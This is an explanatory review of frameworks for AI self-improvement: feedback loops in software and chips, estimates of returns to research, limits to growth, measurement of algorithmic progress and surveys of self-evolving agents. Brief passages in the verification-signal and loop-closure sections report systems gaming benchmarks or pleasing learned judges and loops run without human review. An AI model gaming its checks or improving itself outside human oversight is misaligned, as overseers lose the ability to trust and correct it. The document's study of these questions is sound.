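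The parameter *r* is the number of times output doubles when accumulated input doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below. In any loop, *r* must eventually fall below 1 because the technology approaches a physical limit.

For software, the input is research effort and the main evidence is how quickly programs have become more efficient. The estimates of *r* are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard kind of optimisation problem), 1.4 for training image classifiers and 3.5 for problem solvers. These figures leave out new abilities, which would raise *r*, and the shortage of computing power for experiments, which would lower it. Davidson and colleagues put *r* at around 1 or slightly higher, so they give roughly even odds.

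For chip technology, they start from evidence that doubling all the inputs to hardware research has recently produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. They then make several adjustments:

1. If human thinking makes up 60% of those inputs, *r* falls from 5 to about 3.
2. Better chips allow developers to train more capable models as well as run more copies, which might double *r* to 6.
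3. Researchers have already made the easy discoveries, which brings it down to perhaps 4.
4. Some experts think current chip technology is close to its fundamental limits, which brings it down further, though probably not below 1.

An *r* near 4 would easily pass the test, yet Davidson and colleagues give this loop only a 65% chance of accelerating. The 65% is a judgement about how far to trust the calculation and cannot be derived from the steps above.

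The argument for chip production relies on little data. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, which gives an *r* of 1. If the robots also help to improve robot technology, *r* rises above 1. Scarce raw materials could lower *r*, but in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity. The estimate for chip production is the highest of the three and the furthest from existing technology, since no robots can yet build a chip factory.

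Davidson and colleagues combine loops by adding the loops' *r* values. A software loop with an *r* of 0.7 and a chip technology loop with an *r* of 0.6 would each fade out alone, but together they have an *r* of 1.3 and accelerate. This is why the chances increase from the top of the table to the bottom.

The probabilities rise less than they would if the loops were independent. If they were, the chance that at least one of software and chip technology accelerates alone would be 82.5%, already higher than the 75% that Davidson and colleagues give for the two together. They point out that the values are correlated. For example, if extra intelligence turns out not to help much with research, every loop is weaker than it looks.

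More recent evidence is somewhat more favourable to the software loop. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, report central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. The uncertainty is still large, and for two of the three areas the 90% interval includes values well below 1.

The inputs are also hard to separate. Software and computing power grew together over the period that the data cover, so some gains that analysts credit to software may have depended on the extra chips. For example, the transformer, the design behind current language models, gives large gains over older designs when developers train with a lot of computing power but fairly small gains when they don't. A software explosion would have to run on a roughly fixed stock of chips, where *r* could be lower than the historical data suggest.

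### The room for growth

Forethought estimates how far progress could go, separately from whether it accelerates. It measures this in effective compute and assumes that a thousandfold increase produces one jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, as it has in recent years. On that assumption, software has room for about four more such jumps and chip technology for about two. Chip production has room for two, or five with solar power from space.

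These are estimates of where physical limits lie, and progress could stop long before reaching them. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill explain the calculations in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which they call a rough research note.

For software, they compared AI training with human learning. They estimated that a person's brain does about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP over a lifetime of learning, and projected that a future GPT-6 would need 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP of training, 100,000 times as much. If each of GPT-6's operations was about as useful as one of the brain's, matching human efficiency would improve software efficiency by 5 orders of magnitude.

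The limit lies beyond the human brain, since people spend little of their lives on focused study and evolution is a blind search. Davidson and colleagues add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for this, bringing the total to 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13.

The top of that range is a hundred million times the bottom, so the difference between 12 and 13 hardly matters. The starting point of 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP is also uncertain. If a model with the abilities they had in mind needs less training than that, it is already closer to human efficiency and has less room to improve. Evolution may also have made early childhood learning more efficient than the estimate assumes.

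The measure of progress in chip technology is energy efficiency. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that today's standard type of silicon chip could become 50 to 1,000 times more efficient. The middle of that range is about 200, or roughly 2 orders of magnitude. The other 4 orders of magnitude would require a new kind of chip that comes close to Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information.

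At that limit, one joule is enough for about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> erasures. Davidson and colleagues assume ten erasures per operation, which gives 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per joule. Chips in early 2025 performed about 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per joule, roughly 6.5 orders of magnitude fewer. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might be even more efficient than the limit allows if it proves workable.

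The chip production figure is an estimate of how much electricity AI chips could use. Davidson and colleagues put their share at 0.1–0.3% of the world's supply in early 2025 and suppose it could grow a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply about 3,000 times. Together, these would allow a 300,000-fold increase, or about 5 orders of magnitude, and capturing all the sun's energy from space would add another 9. The definition of the loop mentions mines and factories, but based on these figures, power stations matter at least as much.

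### Cases that don't fit neatly

Forethought describes the choice of three loops as "natural but somewhat arbitrary". Chan and colleagues use only two categories, software and hardware, which is enough because they ask whether software alone could drive an explosion and treat all hardware as slow. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists six examples of loops, from new chipmaking tools to an agent that edits its own scaffold.

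Forethought's divisions work well when the order of automation, the delay and the owner all suggest the same category, but in some cases these criteria conflict.

**An algorithm for a new chip.** Suppose an AI writes a training algorithm that runs well only on a chip due next year. The algorithm is software, but nobody can benefit from it until the chip arrives. A forecaster who allowed the usual three months for software would badly underestimate the delay. Credit is also hard to divide, because the algorithm is useless without the chip but makes the chip more valuable. The most accurate classification is a software channel that depends on chip technology.

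**Data from physical experiments.** An AI developer might need the results of thousands of new chemistry experiments to train its next model. This scheme counts data as software, which is supposed to be entirely virtual, but a person or robot has to run the experiments. Chan and colleagues contrast AI research, where an agent can test a change quickly, with biology, where feedback may be slower, noisier or more expensive. The developer would also need a laboratory as well as chips and algorithms. Classifying this data as software is therefore misleading about how long the work takes and who owns it, and probably implies that the work will be automated earlier than it will be.

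Chip design and lithography research are both chip technology. When Nvidia finishes a chip design, a factory can often start printing it without delay. When ASML improves a lithography machine, someone has to build the new machine and install it in a factory before it can print chips. Ord estimates that designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method used to make today's most advanced chips, would take decades. The two companies are also in different countries, so a government with influence over one may have none over the other.

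If AI finds a way for a factory to make 20% more chips with its existing machines, the quantity of chips rises without any change in quality. Forethought counts this as chip technology, because the gain comes from research and needs no new factory. "Quality" and "quantity" are therefore only a rough guide to separating chip technology from chip production, and the better test is whether AI did cognitive or physical work.

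That test also works poorly when AI directs human workers. *The Industrial Explosion* argues that AI will probably direct manual workers before fully autonomous robot factories exist, because this requires only better thinking. If AI managed a construction crew so well that a chip factory opened a year early, it would have increased chip production without using robots. Judged by its result, this belongs to the chip production loop, but it could happen much sooner than Forethought expects that loop to.

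Forethought gives two reasons why slow parts like these shouldn't hold back a whole loop. First, AI will take over the fast parts, and the resulting progress will shorten the other delays. Second, the slow parts often account for a small share of what drives progress. The second reason is fairly convincing for special algorithms and physical data, but it doesn't apply to lithography, because Forethought itself lists ASML's research as one of the larger drivers of chip progress. Forecasts that use this scheme should therefore separate lithography from the rest of chip technology.

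### Money and everything else

None of the three loops covers an AI company that earns more from its customers and spends the money on chips. Suppose a model brings in an extra billion dollars, the company orders more chips, and TSMC hires people to make them. AI has then increased the supply of chips without designing or building any. Classifying this as chip production would suggest that it can't happen until robots can make chips, but it can happen already.

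*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes an economic loop in which higher output pays for further research. A lab can also use money to outbid another lab for the same chips, in which case its own models may improve quickly while the world's computing power stays the same. A classification based on total effective compute would miss this effect, which matters a lot to someone watching a single company.

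The software category is too broad, because it includes every improvement that doesn't involve computing hardware. Chan and colleagues even count better management of research as a software advance. A faster training algorithm, a set of practice problems and a better way to run meetings would all go in the same category, though they have little else in common.

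## Divide software progress into data, training methods, architecture and use of compute

In the three-loop scheme, "software" means everything except chips. The word covers a cleaner set of training text, a new model design and a longer chain of reasoning before each answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes one cut, treating algorithms and data as separate inputs alongside compute. Dividing software into five parts is more useful for classifying channels:

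| Part | What changes | One improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The material the model learns from | A classifier that picks out the web pages most likely to improve a model |
| Architecture | The structure of the model's calculations | The transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM |
| Training algorithms | The procedure that turns data into weights | "Chinchilla" scaling, a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it trains on |
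| Post-training enhancements | What developers do to a model after pretraining | Fine-tuning a model to use a web browser |
| Use of compute at run time | How much computing the model does for each answer | Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering |

The parts differ in cost and in who can work on them. A new architecture is useful only once someone trains a new model with it, which few companies can afford to do at the largest scale. Post-training is much cheaper. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) found in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Yet most of the enhancements they reviewed improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Many groups besides the original developer could therefore make such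 improvements.

Data can also run short while the other parts keep improving, and a single "software" category would hide the shortage. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it.

### Measuring progress by the compute it saves

Researchers measure software progress by its "compute-equivalent gain". If an old method needs *C* units of compute to reach a result and a new one needs *C*/*f* to reach the same result, the gain is *f*.

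Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, applied this to data and model design separately. They took one public collection of training text and one published model recipe for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on different combinations. (A recipe covers both architecture and training algorithms.) For data, the calculation goes like this:

1. Train models on the 2019 text and record the score that 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP buys on a set of ten fairly easy tests.
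2. Train models on the 2025 text and find the smallest amount of computing that reaches the same score. It is about 8.3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP.
3. Divide the first amount by the second. The gain is 12.0.
4. Take the sixth root, because six years passed. The gain is about 1.51 times a year.

The same calculation for model recipes gives a gain of 3.7, or about 1.24 times a year.

A table of gains by part is a poor way to work out the overall rate, because multiplying the separate gains can overstate the total. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives a total gain of 44, but when Patel and Han changed both together, they measured 1.57 times a year, which compounds to only about 15 over six years. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with changes to architecture and training in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a total of 21.7,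 but the measured total was 7.9.

The result also depends on the test. The Pile, one collection in the experiment, includes patents, legal opinions and computer code. It did worse than the 2019 text, probably because the tests reward knowledge of ordinary web prose. A coding test might have ranked the collections differently.

Scale is a bigger concern, because the largest training runs use about ten million times as much compute as these did. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste on bad text. They also think many model improvements mattered mainly because they made huge training runs possible, which a small experiment can't detect. Their result gives good reason to treat data as its own category, but only weak evidence that data matters three times as much as model design at the frontier.

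### Three estimates of the yearly rate

Most estimates of the overall rate come from records of existing models, because repeating years of large training runs would cost too much. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error *L* from its number of weights *N* and its amount of training text *D*:

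*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

*E* is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants. The formula also includes a yearly improvement, so that a newer model behaves like an older one with more weights, trained on more text. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of effective weights and effective text. For example, if effective weights doubled every 24 months and effective text every 12, effective compute would double every 8.

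The paper estimated a doubling every 8.4 months, or a little under 3 times a year. This estimate covers pretraining, including any gains from better data, but not post-training or extra reasoning at run time. The paper measured progress by how well models predict Wikipedia and another standard set of text.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, started from what models can do. The evaluation nonprofit METR measures a model's time horizon: the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In round figures, their reasoning runs as follows:

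- The time horizon of leading models doubled every 7 months, which is about 3.3 times a year.
- Among models that differ mainly in size, doubling the training compute made the horizon about 1.37 times as long.
- At that exchange rate, growth of 3.3 times a year requires about 14 times as much effective compute each year.
- Actual training compute grew about fourfold, which leaves a factor of about 3.5 for software.

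This estimate includes post-training, since the horizon depends on the finished model. Its weak point is the exchange rate, which comes from only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

The highest of the three figures is from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 article by Anson Ho, who also led the 2024 study. Ho's best guess is now a factor of about 10 a year, counting better data and all training compute, including post-training. Ho judged this from several studies without using a formula.

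| Source | Yearly gain | Range | What counts as software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | about 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%, on later data) | Pretraining, including its data |
| Whitfill and colleagues | about 3.5× | 2× to 37× (95%) | Pretraining and post-training |
| Epoch AI | about 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) | Data, pretraining and post-training |

Over five years, a gain of 3 times a year makes training 243 times as efficient, while 10 times a year makes it 100,000 times as efficient. The ranges for the two estimates overlap too much for the data to show which is right, and different definitions of software explain only part of the gap. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated about 9 times a year by looking only at models at the frontier of algorithmic quality. According to Epoch AI, other methods in the same paper gave 6 and 20.

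The labels are also inconsistent. Cunningham and colleagues describe the estimate of 3.5 as covering the "entire stack", but Epoch AI labels it "mostly pre-training". Both descriptions are partly justified. The time horizon reflects post-training, but developers publish too little about how much compute post-training uses for anyone to calculate properly how much more efficient it has become.

The 2024 method also assumes that every lab had equally good software at any given date, which Ho now calls clearly false. Correcting for this could make the estimated rate much slower or faster. Few of these estimates are therefore precise enough to settle an argument, but together they make a rate of severalfold a year plausible.

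All three concern the compute needed for training. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that the supply of AI researchers depends on the compute needed to *run* a model, since reducing it lets more copies run on the same chips. Tadepalli uses one estimate that the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions falls by a factor of about 3.2 a year. That is close to the older figure for training, but a lab could halve the compute needed to run its models without reducing the compute needed to train them.

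### Gains that depend on scale

Effective compute uses a single multiplier for software, which works only if a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and huge training runs. Gundlach and colleagues tested whether this is true.

They began with a small transformer and reversed well-known improvements to see how much computing each had saved. Most had saved less than half. All the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, gave less than a 10-fold gain in efficiency. Adding published estimates for changes they hadn't tested still left the total below 100-fold. Ho and colleagues' estimated rate implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

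Much of the missing gain seems to appear only at larger scales. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one, which took more computing. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and estimated these gains:

- 352 from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer
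- 3.7 from Chinchilla scaling
- 2.6 from all the changes whose gain doesn't depend on scale

Multiplied together, they come to about 3,360. The first two depend on scale and make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

When a method's efficiency gain depends on the size of the run, it is impossible to divide credit cleanly between software and computing power. Suppose a new method is 10 times as efficient as the old one in small runs and 100 times as efficient in large runs. A lab adopts it and increases its computing a thousandfold. The lab's effective compute, measured in units of the old method, rises from 1 to 100,000.

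| Order of changes | Gain credited to software | Gain credited to computing |
|---|---|---|
| New method first, then more computing | 10 | 10,000 |
| More computing first, then new method | 100 | 1,000 |

The lab ends up in the same place either way, and nothing about the two changes makes one order more correct.

Measured progress can continue even when nobody is improving the method. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a blog post, imagines developers who switch to transformers in 2018 and then do nothing except train larger ones. The gap between their models and an LSTM trained with the same compute widens each year, which would count as steady algorithmic progress under the usual measurement. Gundlach and colleagues show the same effect with mixture-of-experts models, a kind of transformer that uses only part of its network for each piece of text. Their gain over LSTMs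 grows by about 63% a year as training runs get bigger, while their gain over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2.

Anyone who reports a gain such as "ten times as efficient" should name the old method it is measured against and the amount of compute used, because the figure means very little without them.

It is less clear how far to trust the large numbers. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, so the figure of 352 relies on extending a curve by about five orders of magnitude, and a small error in the slope would change that figure substantially. Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless think the paper shows conclusively that the simple multiplier is wrong. Epoch AI is more cautious, partly because AI has recently improved a lot without much growth in training compute, and better data would explain that more easily. The finding that some gains depend on scale looks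 solid, but how much past progress it explains is still unclear.

The finding matters most for the software loop, which runs on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case with the formula *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *T* stays at 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* from 100 to 1,000 then adds nothing, because the lab lacks the compute to use the better algorithms.

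The best reply to this worry, which they also give, is that growing computing power may have led labs to methods that work best at large scale. The labs had little reason to look for methods that get more out of a fixed amount of computing power, and they couldn't have tested large-scale methods without large computers. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for more efficient methods, as academic labs with small budgets already do to some extent.

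This reply is a good reason not to treat the historical pattern as a law, but it is much weaker evidence that the alternative methods exist, because leading labs have never had to work for long without more computing power. It also doesn't help to divide past gains between software and computing power, though it suggests that future gains might be easier to divide.

### Synthetic data and other mixed cases

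Synthetic data is hard to classify, even when its effect is easy to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts it as data, while Davidson and colleagues' 2023 review lists data generation among post-training enhancements. It could also count as compute converted into data, because producing it requires running a model, often for a long time.

The measured gain from distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the output of a larger one, depends on whether the larger model's training compute is counted. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of a larger model called BERT and took only 3% as much compute to train. That is a 33-fold gain in efficiency if BERT's own training is left out. A developer starting with neither model saves nothing, because if training BERT takes 100 units of compute, training both takes 103. Distillation saves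 compute when many small models learn from the same larger one. Training BERT and ten small models would take 130 units in all, or 13 per small model.

When a smaller model is distilled from a larger teacher model, researchers usually count only the compute used to train the smaller one, so the contribution of the teacher's compute is counted as software progress. Distillation mostly makes existing abilities cheaper. It doesn't give the leading lab a more capable model for its largest budget, as a better architecture can. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that distillation is the main reason the cost of running a model of a given quality has fallen so fast.

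A workable rule for mixed cases is to classify a gain by which part a developer would have to change back to lose it, and to record separately any computing used to produce it. If a lab adds a million AI-written maths problems to its training set and changes nothing else, removing the problems removes the gain, so the improvement belongs under data, with a note of the computing used to write the problems. If the lab must also rewrite its training program so that the small model can learn from the large one's probabilities, reversing either change loses the gain. The case then belongs under both data and training algorithms, and the lab shouldn't try to split the credit.

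Reasoning models also belong under both training methods and use of compute. Developers post-train them to reason at length, and the models then use more compute on each answer. Without either the training or the extra compute, most of the benefit would be lost. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but at a much higher running cost. An analyst who looked only at training would miss that cost.

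Software written for particular chips is easy to count twice. Suppose a lab has 1,000 chips and uses 60% of their capacity, which gives it 600 units of useful computing. It buys another 1,000, but connecting them is difficult and use falls to 40%. Its engineers then rewrite the training code and bring use back to 60%, so useful computing has doubled to 1,200 units. Someone who credits the chips with a factor of 2 and the new code with a factor of 1.5 will report a threefold gain. Under the rule, the new code belongs with training algorithms, but the analyst has to count useful computing rather than chips.

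The rule is hard to apply because testing what happens without a change can require another training run, and outsiders rarely know how much computing a lab spent on generating data. Some cases also belong in two categories, so the categories no longer add up to a total. For a study of AI improving AI, the most serious problem is that the rule puts both web pages that people filtered and problems that a model wrote under "data". Only the model-written problems are clearly a channel, so each entry also has to include who or what did the work.

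## Identify which part of an AI agent changes

Developers work on data, architecture and training algorithms before releasing a model. An agent can keep improving after release, often without more training. Suppose a coding agent keeps failing because it doesn't install a package before running the tests. Its developer could train the model on those failures. The agent could also save a note to install the package first, write a script to install it, or pass each job to a second agent that checks the setup. Each change fixes the bug, but retraining is expensive and hard to inspect, while anyone can read or delete the note.

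Several surveys by machine-learning researchers classify systems by the part that changes. These surveys are far more detailed than the schemes forecasters use, and they often classify the same system differently.

### What evolves, when, how and where

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into four components: the model, its context, its tools and its architecture. Context means the prompts and memory that the model reads. Architecture means how the agent's steps, or several agents, fit together. In the package example, retraining changes the model, the note changes the context, the script changes the tools and the second agent changes the architecture.

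They describe self-evolution with a short formula, *f*(Π, τ, *r*) = Π′. Here Π is the agent as it stands, τ is the record of what it did on a task, and *r* is the feedback it received. The procedure *f* uses all three to produce a changed agent, Π′. Gao and colleagues then ask four questions about the change:

| Question | Categories |
|---|---|
| What evolves? | Model, context, tools or architecture |
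| When? | During a task or between tasks |
| How? | Through rewards, through imitation or in populations |
| Where? | In general-purpose agents or in specialised ones, such as agents for coding, finance or medicine |

The survey subdivides the components. For models, it separates direct changes to the weights from changes in the experience a model learns from, such as practice tasks the model invents. It divides context into prompts and memory, and architecture into single agents and groups of agents. For tools, an agent may create new ones, refine the ones it has, or get better at choosing among hundreds.

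An agent can improve during a task, while working on the problem in front of it, or between tasks, by reviewing finished work for lessons that will help later. Either can happen through material placed in the prompt, further training on worked examples, or reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour. We therefore can't tell from the timing of an improvement whether the agent's weights changed.

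Rewards can be written criticism, the model's own confidence, an outside result such as a passed test, or signals that nobody labelled as rewards. In imitation, the agent copies complete examples of good work, which may come from itself, other agents or both. Population methods keep many variants and build on the best, have a model play against versions of itself, or evolve whole teams. Gao and colleagues also compare methods by whether an agent learns from live interaction or stored records, whether those records come from its current version, and whether it is rewarded for each step or only for the final result.

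An agent counts as self-evolving only if its changes come from its own experience and have a lasting effect on its behaviour, and if it does some of the exploring or learning on its own initiative. Ordinary distillation doesn't qualify, because the larger model produces the training examples without regard to the smaller model's performance so far.

Gao and colleagues don't apply these conditions strictly, because the field is young and few systems would meet them. For example, they include Test-Time Self-Improvement, which briefly retrains a model for a hard problem and then resets the weights, so the changes don't last. Inclusion in the survey is therefore weak evidence that a system meets the definition.

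The components also overlap, since 18 of the 24 methods in the survey's main table change more than one of the four. That table lists the Darwin Gödel Machine only under prompts and architecture, but another table in the same survey marks it as changing tools too. A count of systems that change tools would therefore depend on which table the analyst used.

### Model updates and scaffold updates

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* starts with a simpler division. It writes an agent as a pair, (θ, Σ), in which θ stands for the weights and Σ for the scaffold. In slightly simplified notation, one round of self-improvement is:

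*A*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *U*(*A*<sub>1:*t*</sub>, *E*<sub>*t*</sub>)

*A* is the agent and *t* counts the rounds. *E* is what running the current agent on some tasks produces, such as test results, criticism or a proposed edit. *U* is the rule that turns *E* into a lasting change. The rule can use every version so far, *A*<sub>1:*t*</sub>, so it can go back to an earlier one if the latest is worse.

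The current conversation, half-finished plans and other temporary material don't count as part of the agent. On this definition, an agent that rereads its draft and corrects a mistake has not improved itself unless it also saves the lesson and uses it in later work.

In model improvement, the weights change and the scaffold stays fixed. In scaffold improvement, it is the other way round. The survey sorts model improvement by the signal that drives it, and scaffold improvement mainly by the component that changes:

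| Target | Category | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Generated demonstrations | The agent writes examples, and the model trains on them |
| Model | Evaluative feedback | The agent scores, compares or criticises answers, and the verdicts guide training |
| Model | Exploratory experience | The agent acts in a real or simulated environment, and the model trains on the results |
| Scaffold | Prompts | The agent's instructions or examples change |
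| Scaffold | Memory | The agent changes what it stores or how it organises and retrieves it |
| Scaffold | Tools | The agent gets better at choosing tools, refines them or creates new ones |
| Scaffold | Full scaffold | The agent redesigns several parts together |

Because the scheme sorts its two halves by different criteria, it can separate similar cases. For example, an agent that trains on failed software tests belongs under exploratory experience, while one that writes the failures down belongs under memory, a category whose name doesn't indicate that the agent learned from tests. Someone looking for every system driven by test results would have to search both halves.

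A skill is a routine that an agent has learned and can reuse. It might be stored in a script, a prompt, a memory or the weights, so skills don't fit neatly into either half. The survey therefore treats them as a separate dimension and distinguishes them by what they act on. A routine for collecting wood in a game does a task, while a routine for tidying the agent's memory changes the agent. If the agent improves the tidying routine, it has improved one of the ways it improves itself.

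Scaffold changes are usually faster and easier to undo than changes to the weights, but they aren't necessarily minor. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) argue that inspectors should check more than whether a model has new weights. In their example, an agent writes a script that runs tests in isolation and keeps it for later rounds. The agent can then check repairs that it couldn't check before, although its weights are the same.

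Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues start from a limit on how good an agent's work can get. If the work scores 0.6 for quality and the best score the agent can reach is 0.9, its future gains can't add up to more than 0.3, so the gains from repeated revision must eventually shrink towards zero. A better scaffold might raise the score the agent can reach and so make room for more gains, but they assume that frozen weights still impose some final maximum. Progress could then speed up for a while, but it would eventually have to level off.

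The paper proposes an experiment to test this, but it has not been run. The paper does report that the amount of code changed fell steadily from commit to commit across 401 AI-assisted development sessions. But human programmers showed the same pattern before AI tools existed, so a fixed scaffold may not be the cause. The practical advice is still sound, because the Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its test score with frozen weights.

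### What improves, and who checks it

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 into four categories by what the system improves. It puts work on theory, limits and safety in a separate group.

| What improves | Examples | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in deployment | Revising an answer, adjusting the weights for one problem, building a library of skills | 393 | 31% |
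| Policy through training | Training on problems, answers or rewards that the model produced | 340 | 27% |
| The evaluator | Making better judges, verifiers and scoring guides | 318 | 25% |
| The research process | Proposing hypotheses, running experiments, discovering algorithms | 139 | 11% |
| Separate group | Theory, limits and safety | 60 | 5% |

"Policy" means how the model acts, as determined by its weights. Revising a draft is classified under deployment even if it leaves no lasting change, and it is the largest line of work in the collection. The definition in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* would exclude much of this work.

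The other axis is loop closure, which depends on who validates an improvement. With a human *in* the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human *on* the loop, an automatic signal such as a test result guides the improvement, while people audit the outcome and decide whether to deploy it. In a closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its own changes without human review. In nearly all the papers, a human is on the loop.

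It is hard to see how a published experiment could be a fully closed loop, because researchers check the results before they write them up. A-Evolve-Training comes closest. Over several weeks, it ran four rounds of post-training on a model with 30 billion weights, choosing the data, launching the runs and deciding what to keep, with no person in the loop. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry scored 0.87. At one point its internal test score kept reaching record highs while the outside score stayed flat, and the system changed its search to stop relying on the internal score. People had still set the objective and the range of options. Anyone who calls a loop "closed" should therefore state which decisions the system made.

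Chen and colleagues use the axes to separate bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard, from open-ended RSI, in which it also changes the standard or the machinery that produces improvements. A closed loop that improves its own evaluator is therefore very important in their scheme, though they found very few examples.

To build the collection, they searched for papers on seven topics, including self-rewarding training and self-modifying agents, and kept 871 after removing irrelevant results. They then added 379 papers on three topics that the search had covered poorly: evaluation methods, training during use, and self-play that starts without outside data. One person classified the papers by topic and by keywords in the title and abstract, and corrected the mistakes.

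The categories are more useful than the counts, since the percentages partly reflect these choices. Evaluation methods would have a smaller share if nobody had searched for them in the second stage. About 54 of the added papers are only loosely relevant but remain in the totals. Only one person coded the papers, so there is no measure of how often someone else would have agreed, but Chen and colleagues released every assignment for anyone to check.

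### Ranking the signals that verify improvement

Evaluation gets its own category because every improvement loop needs some way to tell which changes are better. Chen and colleagues rank the available signals from most to least reliable:

1. Formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, are sound by construction, so a system can run for many rounds without accepting a false proof.
2. Execution feedback comes from running code, tests or benchmarks. It is reliable but incomplete, because a faulty program can pass its tests and a system can eventually game any fixed benchmark.
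3. Learned judges are models that grade other models' work. They can't reliably grade work beyond their own competence, and a system can learn to please them.
4. Intrinsic signals include a model's confidence and the agreement among its own answers. They are the cheapest and the easiest to game.

The less reliable signals cover more tasks. For example, a model can report its confidence in a poem, but a proof checker can't assess a poem.

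Systems with more reliable signals have generally improved themselves more, which Chen and colleagues describe as a pattern in the literature rather than a measured law. They cite an experiment by Bentley DeVilling in which models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without any outside check. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, but it rose again when a verification step was added in the third round.

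A reliable signal doesn't guarantee stable training, though. In work by Jianzhe Lin that the same survey cites, coding models trained on genuine pass-or-fail results improved and then collapsed within a single run, sometimes to a score near zero. The ranking therefore helps in judging whether a measured gain is real, but it is a poor guide to whether training will stay stable.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) gives another reason to record the signal. More than two thirds of the self-improvement systems it surveys check their work against a fixed target that a machine can verify. Across 22 fields, whether anyone had built a self-improvement loop depended on whether a machine could check the work, not on how good models already were at it. Five fields had competent models but no such check. This finding depends on how the paper rated each field, so it needs an independent test, but it fits the heavy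 concentration of research on code and mathematics.

Choosing what to research is harder to rank. An earlier abstract of *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) put it at the top. The later version splits it into judging proposed directions and deciding which questions to consider. Judging a direction is a kind of verification, and researchers can test a model on this by comparing its judgments with those of expert reviewers. Deciding which questions to consider comes before any verification, so it doesn't belong in the ranking. The later version is better, because even a perfect proof checker can't show that a theorem is no longer worth proving.

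### Getting better at making updates

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) organises the field around two overlapping goals, which are to design AI infrastructure automatically and to repair and optimise existing systems. It compares methods by what the system updates, what feedback it uses, what later versions inherit and what stays under outside control. Inheritance is a useful addition because later rounds can't build on a change that the next version loses.

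They also set separate criteria for task gains, retained capabilities and improved update procedures. If a round of changes raises an agent's score on coding tasks from 50 to 60, that is a task gain. The agent has retained its capabilities if it can still do everything else it could do before. Its update procedure has improved only if the agent has got better at improving itself, which Yampolskiy's definition of recursive self-improvement also requires. For example, given the same starting program and computing power, the old version might find edits worth 2 points and the new version edits worth 4.

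Wu and colleagues conclude that existing systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, have become better at producing the next ones. They find no proof yet of self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

### One system in every scheme

The Self-Adapting Language Model, or SEAL, fits several categories at once. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, designed it so that a model could decide how to train itself on new material. The model does this by writing a "self-edit", which contains training data, training settings or both. In one experiment, SEAL learned facts from short passages:

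1. The model reads a passage and writes several self-edits, each a list of statements that follow from the passage.
2. A training program updates a copy of the model on each self-edit.
3. Each updated copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The program finds the self-edits that helped most and trains the model to write more like them.

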